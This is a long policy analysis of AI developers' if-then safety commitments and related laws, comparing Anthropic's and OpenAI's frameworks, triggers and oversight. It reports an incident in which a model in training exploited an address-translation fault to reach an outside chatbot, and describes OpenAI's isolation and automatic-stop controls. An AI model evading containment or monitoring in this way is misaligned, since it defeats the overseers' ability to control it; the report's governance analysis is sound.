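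### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

Karnofsky had worked on these ideas with METR (then called ARC Evals), a Berkeley non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR urged developers to move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". It asked them to state which capabilities they could not yet handle safely, what protections they had, how they would test, when they would pause and how outsiders could check. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough and did not want them to replace regulation.

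Anthropic (2023) had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 covers models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as a catastrophe. Level 2 covered the company's models at the time, which might provide some information about weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

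The comparison with germs fails at the higher levels because the strictest biosafety rules apply to pathogens that scientists can already study, whereas Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, which it called "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic therefore left level 4 undefined and promised to define the tests for it before training any level 3 model.

Unlike Karnofsky's later example, Anthropic's policy included a timetable. The company would test a model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computation behind a model that also counts improvements in technique. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. If the tests trigger at 1 and the danger point is 6, a model just below the trigger at 0.99 would be tested again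 at 3.96, before it became dangerous. With a smaller buffer, such as a danger point of 3, the model could become dangerous between tests.

If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new test, amend the policy and continue. This is sensible if the warning was false, but it leaves the company to decide whether its own tests' warnings are valid. Anthropic's board had to approve amendments, and the company promised to publish them before they took effect.

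Anthropic could therefore change the promise, though not secretly. One LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. This is slightly overstated, because a company that openly abandons a promise may lose employees and customers. But that risk constrains a company much less than a law would, and it is weakest when a pause would hurt the company most.

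The idea spread to other companies at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, where 16 developers signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" without safeguards, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

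The Seoul text requires each company to set thresholds but lets the company choose them, so one signatory could set a threshold a hundred times higher than another's and both would comply. Twelve companies had published policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds.

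### What should set off the response?

A developer or lawmaker could instead use an estimate of risk, the computation used in training, or a safety case as the trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The four triggers differ in how early they warn and how they go wrong.

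| Trigger | What somebody measures | How early it warns | How it can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations in training | Before training starts | Misses small, efficient models and catches large, harmless ones |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | During training or before release | Testers miss an ability, or mistake success in a test for danger outside it |
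| Estimated risk | The probability and size of a harm | Whenever someone can make a credible estimate | The estimate rests on guesses about people as well as models |
| Safety case | Whether evidence supports the argument that the model is safe | At whatever stage the rule requires the argument | The argument omits a danger, or the judge accepts a weak one |

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because a developer can calculate it in advance and an outsider can verify it. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts.

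But as methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the European threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better data and new designs can also raise a model's ability without more computation. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to compensate, but that burdens developers of harmless models. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, but widely agreed that nobody should rely on them alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

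An estimate of risk comes closest to what people care about. Measuring capability alone can mislead, because the danger from a model that gives expert advice on weapons also depends on whether a beginner can buy the materials. Strict controls on companies that make DNA to order could prevent an attack even if the advice were perfect, and a risk estimate can take such controls into account.

The numbers are hard to find. If 20 people a year tried to use a model for a biological attack, 1% of them got past its safeguards and 10% of those succeeded, there would be 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If 200 people tried, there would be one every five years. Testers can learn something about the safeguards and the chance of success, but nobody knows how many people would try. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds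 that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should serve only as an initial filter to identify models worth examining, while capability thresholds can be a key trigger for extra safeguards. This division seems right, since a crude but easy measure does little harm if it only triggers a test. A safety case fits best at the last stage, when a developer already knows that a model is capable and has to show that the safeguards work.

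### When the tests are inconclusive

Every trigger except compute can leave the developer unsure whether the model has met it. The rule then needs a default, which could be either "act once danger is shown" or "act unless danger is ruled out". While the developer remains unsure, only the second requires it to act.

Karnofsky's 10% figure illustrates how far apart they are. Ignoring the control group for simplicity, suppose a developer asks 29 beginners to attempt a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon, with the model's help. If all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, because at a rate of 10% the chance of 29 failures is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If seven or more succeed, it can be 95% confident that the rate is above 10%. One to six successes would be inconclusive.

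Under "act once danger is shown", the developer releases the model without new safeguards unless at least seven beginners succeed. It would therefore release a model with a true success rate of 20%, twice the threshold, without them about 64% of the time. Under "act unless danger is ruled out", a single success is enough to require the safeguards, so the developer would almost never release that model without them. But it would also have to add them about 44% of the time to a model with a true rate of only 2%. Testing more beginners would reduce both errors, but even 29 would cost $1.45 million if each had Karnofsky's budget and six months.

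Both defaults are precautionary in a weak sense, because the developer acts before anybody has made a weapon. Only "act unless danger is ruled out" is precautionary in the strong sense, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement does. Karnofsky's basic formula, "if an AI model has capability X", reads like the weaker default, but his buffer moves it towards the stronger one. So does his proposal for "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. He wrote that once a model does well on those, developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous, because no practical test is left to show otherwise.

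The choice of default made little difference while models failed the easy tests, because failure ruled out the danger either way, but it matters once models pass. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out a dangerous capability.

Karnofsky came to think the inconclusive zone is much wider than he had assumed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic entered it with one model in May 2025 and was still there nine months later, despite a large controlled trial. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

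A strict default can also distort the tests when many results are inconclusive. If a company must stop training after an inconclusive result, everyone who interprets the results has a reason to find them conclusive. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists this incentive among the company's reasons for changing its policy.

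This is a good argument for an outside judge, and for choosing the default according to how burdensome the response would be. "Act unless danger is ruled out" is easier to defend for a filter than for a pause of several years, where METR's worry about tests that constantly produce false alarms becomes serious. But if the possible harm is extinction, waiting until the danger is shown may mean waiting too long, so a developer can't choose the weaker default just because the response is burdensome.

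Some critics want a much higher standard for ruling out danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that tests for every problem anyone has thought of are not enough, because "Blank map is not blank territory". In the commenter's view, developers also need strong evidence that no unforeseen problem could cause a catastrophe, and should pause if they can't estimate the danger. The commenter is right about unforeseen problems, but making this standard a condition for training might amount to a permanent ban, as the pause letter's standard might. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A usable rule therefore has to state how much confidence is enough, as the 95% in the example does.

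### Safeguards that do not exist yet

An if-then commitment can also fail because nobody can carry out the response. Painter (2025) describes this problem in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, based on his work advising companies on their policies as METR's policy director. Many of these policies draw on a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. The middle of the scale is security strong enough to keep out criminal hackers. The higher levels are for keeping out governments, and experts disagree about whether a company can do that at all, or for how long.

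Automating AI research is the capability that most clearly requires such security. A model that can improve itself or its successors might soon acquire abilities its developer never tested for, so Painter thinks any of the other dangers become hard to rule out. Yet RAND's report describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach the necessary protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

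Limited staff is another obstacle, since some developers at the frontier have fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean halting all research and moving the whole team to security. Better security tools for small companies would help, and Painter asked security researchers to build them.

METR anticipated part of this in 2023, when it suggested that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause if the necessary protection was far beyond current science. Such a commitment is specific, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to argue that its model has not met the trigger.

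That argument is becoming harder to support with tests. METR built a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and found that the models of the time did about as well as people in their first two hours. Painter said in February 2025 that models might soon master even tasks of this length. Developers could then no longer argue that a model is safe because it fails such tasks. They would need evidence that their monitoring and controls work on a capable model. He also suggested new triggers, such as how much a company uses AI in its own research, or reports of incidents. Measures of use could give some warning, but incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

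### Dangers that do not fit the form

Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments have further limits that better tests would not remove. They suit sudden catastrophes that a developer can prevent much better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which he thinks people may have to handle by noticing them and reacting. Developers also cannot write a trigger for a danger nobody has foreseen. He points out that one safeguard can cover several dangers, so strong security for the model's weights might help anyway. That holds for dangers that involve stealing the weights, but security would do little against harm from ordinary, authorised use.

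He also did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulators to eventually impose stricter rules than companies would choose for themselves. Until then, he accepted "escape clauses" for developers whose rivals ignored the rules.

### Have models already passed the triggers?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, asks readers to imagine the commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020. Developers would have had to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed "some degree of agentic capabilities". Models have since done all of these things, or nearly. The post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. It argues that it doesn't matter much whether models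 have strictly met each condition, because a developer should act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

A developer could reply that nobody made these commitments in 2020, and that a critic looking back will tend to pick triggers that models have since met. The listed triggers are also too broad. A program that books a meeting room on its own shows some degree of agentic capability, but hardly anyone would halt the industry over it. The proposed condition for ending a halt is also weak, since safety researchers may never agree.

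But the post identifies a weakness in rules that developers write as they go. A company that already knows what its models can do may set a trigger just beyond their abilities, and do so again with each new model. This can happen without bad faith, because abilities that seemed alarming in 2020 are now familiar. Anthropic's promise to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model partly protected against this, because the company had to choose the next trigger before any of its models came near it. If a trigger is public and dated, outsiders can also notice when a developer moves it.

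## How specific are the AI frameworks and laws now in force?

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for its next safety level in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". The company has revised the policy six times since then, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

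OpenAI has spread its rules over several documents. The main one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) explains how it complies with California and EU law and calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The newest document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared on 18 November 2026 and covers how the company handles models from training to release.

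The two main frameworks answer the seven specification questions as follows.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "The most severe potential harms", with no general figure. Four thresholds cover known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research. | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, through biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. |
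| Evidence | A "strong argument" about risk, with no tests fixed in advance. | Test scores fixed in advance, followed by "holistic judgment". |
| Response | Keep present protections or better ones. The strictest measures are recommendations to the whole industry. | At the High level, safeguards before release. At the Critical level, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. |
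| Force | Firm for reporting and for existing protections, an aim for much of the rest. | Safeguards are "required", but leadership can reject its advisers' recommendations. |
| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board in some cases. | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. |
| Timing | A Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analysis for much more capable models. | Tests before each release that the framework covers, and during development if forecasts justify them. |
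| Exit | No condition for lifting a protection. | The halt ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI may lower safeguards, within limits, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. |

### Promises, options and aims

Some of Anthropic's duties are firm and easy to check. The company will publish a Risk Report at least every six months, so anyone could tell if it missed one. The report sets out the dangers of Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for going ahead. Anthropic will share the full text with at least 200 employees and disclose every redaction in the public version.

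Anthropic's promises about the models themselves are looser. The firmest covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical or biological weapon. For these, Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. A tester could in principle check this minimum by trying the same attacks on the old and new filters. But the protections are meant to support a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic only "expects" to be able to make that argument.

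For more dangerous abilities, the policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks every developer should do. For a model that could replace the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to design a new biological weapon, the industry column calls for security "roughly in line with" the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand capable governments. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers. The company says it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally because of what its rivals might do.

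Under another clause, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the protections described in a Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If a report described a rule that two people must approve any access to a model's weights, Anthropic could later require only one, provided that it disclosed the change. It "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The clause is better than no reporting, because employees and critics would learn of the change, though usually only in the next report, up to six months later.

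Some of Anthropic's most precise statements are not binding. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had competed for rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but the goal had a measure and a deadline, and the company could have publicly missed it.

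OpenAI's framework contains the clearest order in either document, to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level. But the order appears in a column of "guidelines", and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which it could do before building them. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, so a written list alone would not be enough, but OpenAI's own leadership decides what is sufficient.

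OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework two weeks before its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first such model on 1 September. The announcement refers to "stronger safeguards during development and before release", which is closer to the passage on minimising risk than to the order to halt.

### Can outsiders tell when a model crosses a threshold?

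Even a precise threshold can be confirmed too late. OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as Critical if a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, every four weeks), "sustainably for several months". If confirming this took three months, the company would already have built about three new generations. The framework therefore adds an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't define it numerically.

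Other thresholds depend on adjectives. A model is High for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". That surely includes a bank's network and excludes an old home router, but it is unclear whether it includes a town council's network. The hypothetical rule on break-ins earlier in this report avoided this problem by specifying the networks and the number of successes, but it covered less as a result.

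Anthropic's wording has become more exact in places. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that could "significantly help" a team make new weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has been a model that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of how many there are. The team has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes, and the comparison is with the best AI models of 2023. The harm now need only match that of COVID-19. Two experts could still disagree about whether a particular model meets the threshold, but they would be considering the same team and the same weapon. Anthropic has also tried several definitions of its threshold for automated AI research, with less success.

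Even a good definition leaves open what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but it is not required to act on any score. If a model stays below all of them, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that it lacks the dangerous ability. If a model exceeds one, the group may conclude that it has the ability or ask for deeper tests.

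In practice OpenAI has been stricter than this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI also applied the same standard to some earlier models. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions these cases as something the company has done "out of an abundance of caution". That description of past conduct doesn't establish whether OpenAI must act the next time it cannot rule out danger, when it might have more to lose by acting.

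Anthropic's written policy moved the other way. The October 2024 version required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the developer. In version 3.4, the demand for strong arguments appears mainly in the recommendations to the industry. Anthropic itself must describe the risk to the public and explain why the benefits justify it.

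The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) give an idea of what such an account contains. The part on models that pursue unintended goals makes eight main claims, including that a severe and pervasive flaw of this kind is "very unlikely" to exist without the company knowing. If one did exist, the resulting catastrophe would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A step-by-step argument is more informative than a pass mark because critics can challenge each step.

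But words such as these need figures beside them, because two readers can accept every claim and still arrive at very different risks. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%. If the flaw would otherwise lead to catastrophe, that reader is left with a risk of 0.25%. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% is left with a risk of 4.5%, which is 18 times as high.

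### Who decides, and when

Company employees or executives make nearly all these judgements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any plans that depend on it. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already impose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board.

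Anthropic must have an outside reviewer only when its report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The trust may also ask for a review. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their disagreements. They receive the report after the two executives have approved it and then have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them. Their criticism cannot stop a release, though it might embarrass the company into changing course.

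About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. It covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company that followed its procedures but made a reckless decision would still pass.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company will have outsiders test a model's abilities if it thinks the release warrants this and if testing is "available and feasible". Similarly, under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, its release depends on a safety case that the company's own governance bodies must find good enough. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore happen again at any of the three companies.

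Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but it has no deadline for making that determination. If staff began using a model in March and the company made its determination in June, publication in July could be on time.

The frameworks are least specific about when a developer may lift a safeguard. METR lists nine elements that developers' policies tend to share, among them conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, but none is a condition for lifting a safeguard. OpenAI's framework does allow the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and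 judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. This condition concerns a rival's conduct, and neither METR's list nor OpenAI's framework specifies what evidence about a model itself would justify relaxing a filter.

### A rule with a stopwatch

OpenAI's newest document comes much closer to a complete rule, though for a narrow problem. The document, summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without any connection to the internet, because it does not yet trust training alone to make them behave safely. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job. A central control can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds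 of an order to stop.

This rule has an observable trigger, a response and a time limit, and nobody has to weigh all the evidence before it takes effect. It grew out of incidents, including one on 20 September 2026, when a model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 recounts, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds because it removes the need for a person to decide. A fast switch would have made little difference if people had still needed hours to decide to use it.

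Moving from one stage to the next still depends on judgement. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, but it doesn't have to every time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier model goes through further reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". Neither the proposed requirement nor the ideal is binding yet, though OpenAI is writing a framework to turn these practices into rules.

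### How evaluators scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison dates from December 2025. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and two colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from established practice in safety-critical industries and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%.

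They also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The best framework could therefore have gained 17 percentage points by adopting its competitors' practices, but nearly half of the available marks were for things that no company did fully. The frameworks most often lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability threshold for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that explicit numerical limits were typically missing.

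A total score like this does not separate specificity from adequacy, since a framework can lose marks either for being vague or for leaving something out. The listed gaps are easier to interpret. A framework that sets no limit on risk is not specific enough, because nobody can tell which remaining danger the company would refuse to accept. If it includes no search for unknown dangers, it is inadequate, however exact its wording elsewhere.

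The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each, and no company got better than a D for its preparations against extinction or loss of control. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its standards are probably demanding. But SaferAI reached a similarly low verdict using a checklist that anyone can reapply.

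Both evaluations cover a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A new score could be higher or lower. Anthropic has since added regular Risk Reports and rules for outside review, which should raise its score, but it has withdrawn the fixed safeguards it once attached to future thresholds. OpenAI's scores are less out of date, because the Preparedness Framework that evaluators read in 2025 was still in use the following summer.

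### What the laws add

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI notes that frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This helps explain why the laws mostly require companies to write a framework but let them decide what it contains.

| Law | Which harms it covers | Who sets the trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds | The developer | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents |
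| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, much the same as in California | The developer | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, with no casualty figure | Lawmakers for coverage, the developer for risk levels | Assess and reduce the risks; under the Code, do not proceed if they are unacceptable |

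SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. These developers must explain how they set their capability thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one. The law sets no capability thresholds of its own and requires no specific safeguards. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

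California's law therefore makes companies' frameworks legally binding, which the frameworks cannot do on their own. It also partly settles who judges compliance, because a court can decide whether a company followed its commitments. But the court judges the company against commitments the company wrote itself, and only after the event.

The European rules go further in specifying, at least in outline, how developers should respond when risks are too high. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. A developer that signs the code must define levels of risk in terms of what models can do, state in advance which risks it would accept, and not go ahead if the risks exceed that standard. The developer still writes the standard, though the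 European Commission's AI Office can challenge it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how much difference these laws make. It follows California law in counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts only thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so an attack that killed 200 people would not qualify.

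The governance framework's biological and chemical tiers repeat the older framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, even though one would expect its lower bar for harm to come with a lower bar for action. In both frameworks, the lower threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI could reply that this threshold suits both definitions of harm, since a novice who can make such a weapon might kill 50 people or 5,000. That is reasonable for biology but less convincing for cyberattacks, where the top tier also copies the old threshold even though the bar for harm fell from hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to one billion.

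In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. The European code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's governance framework covers the subject again. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It sets tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, so no defined level of risk triggers action. It prefers to monitor how people use its models after release.

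The governance framework is clear about how OpenAI responds to risk when releasing a model and vaguer about how it responds earlier. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. The company does not define "acceptable" with a number. It weighs the scale and probability of the harm against the safeguards and records its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. That requirement is useful because it makes the company write down in advance what would change its mind.

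None of these frameworks or laws has a regulator decide which models are too dangerous. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. In November 2026, its chief executive set out principles for legislation of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

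### Does young science excuse loose wording?

Companies defend flexible wording on the ground that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Anthropic has made the case most fully, and it has experience to draw on. Its policy of 2023 was specific about methods. It set a three-month interval between tests, a sixfold safety buffer and a share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortfalls:

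- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests without formally amending the policy.
- It had left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.
- It had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, because no technique could predict the buffer with confidence.

The company concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk and that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led staff to test often instead of testing well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because they might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

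This defence is partly convincing, because some looseness about evidence and response honestly reflects what developers do not yet know. A promise to maintain a sixfold buffer is of little use if nobody can measure the buffer, and a company still using tests from 2023 would be asking its models questions they can now answer easily. Turner and Hartzell's point about evidence and remedy also applies, since a developer that does not understand a danger cannot list the right safeguards against it years ahead.

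But the defence covers only those two questions. A company could decide today, without further scientific progress, whether an outside reviewer sees a Risk Report before or after the executives approve it, and how soon it must determine that an internal model is more dangerous than the last. These are choices about who holds power and how quickly they must act. The defence also doesn't explain why the wording changes from "will" to "expect to" halfway down a column, which a company could also settle now.

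Both companies' practice also suggests that commitments can be precise on less settled matters. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set its goal for testing its filters, and it warned that research progress was hard to predict, but it finished almost three months early. OpenAI put a number on self-improvement. If that number turns out to be wrong, critics can point to it and the company can change it, which is what Applegate meant by treating precautionary rules as provisional.

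A developer could commit to fixed rules for one model and still be free to replace them all for the next. Before testing each model, it could publish the tests, the passing scores and the measures it would take after a failure. Neither framework requires this. OpenAI comes closest because it sets its indicative scores beforehand, but it keeps the right to discount the results.

The laws may make companies less willing to make specific commitments. When Anthropic finished its tests three days late in 2024, it admitted the lapse and changed the interval. Under California's law, a company that missed a deadline in its published framework by three days could face a fine, while one that had promised only to test "regularly" would not have broken its promise even if it had tested half as often.

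## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds?

Anthropic first had to act on one of its thresholds in May 2025, before releasing its Claude Opus 4 model. The company could no longer rule out, as it had with every earlier model, that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not shown that Opus 4 could give such help, but it applied its level 3 safeguards anyway, adding filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection for the model's weights.

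This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work. Anthropic had named the danger in advance, and the safeguards were ready when customers got the model. The company treated inconclusive tests as a reason to act, so nobody had to settle whether Opus 4 was really dangerous. But the response was fairly easy to make, since filters did not stop Anthropic from selling the model. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the same result called for a long pause.

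Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed what level 3 security had to withstand by changing a footnote. The old footnote excluded only employees who were both highly skilled and working for a state. The new one excluded any employee who was either sophisticated or state-compromised, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee acting alone, or an ordinary one whom a government had bribed.

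Anthropic called this revision minor. Few organisations can reliably stop a determined insider, so the old standard may have been unrealistic. But when a company loosens a standard days before it has to comply, outsiders cannot tell whether it could have met the original.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It then retrospectively raised its rating of the danger from known weapons, though not above "low". Even a rule with a good trigger and a prompt response can protect people less than everyone believes if nobody keeps checking that the response works.

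Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy had already found weaknesses in its testing. The most serious was that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, either scoring the best of several attempts at a question or asking the model to reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but it conceded that its rough predictions of how fast abilities would grow, which it had used in place of the sixfold buffer, might not be good enough in future.

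The threshold for AI that automates research worked much less well than the one for weapons. Anthropic moved it when its models came close, struggled to measure whether they had reached the new threshold, and had few firm duties once it declared that threshold met.

### From an entry-level researcher to two years in one

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two. A model would cross the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" (quoted by GovAI), and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities.

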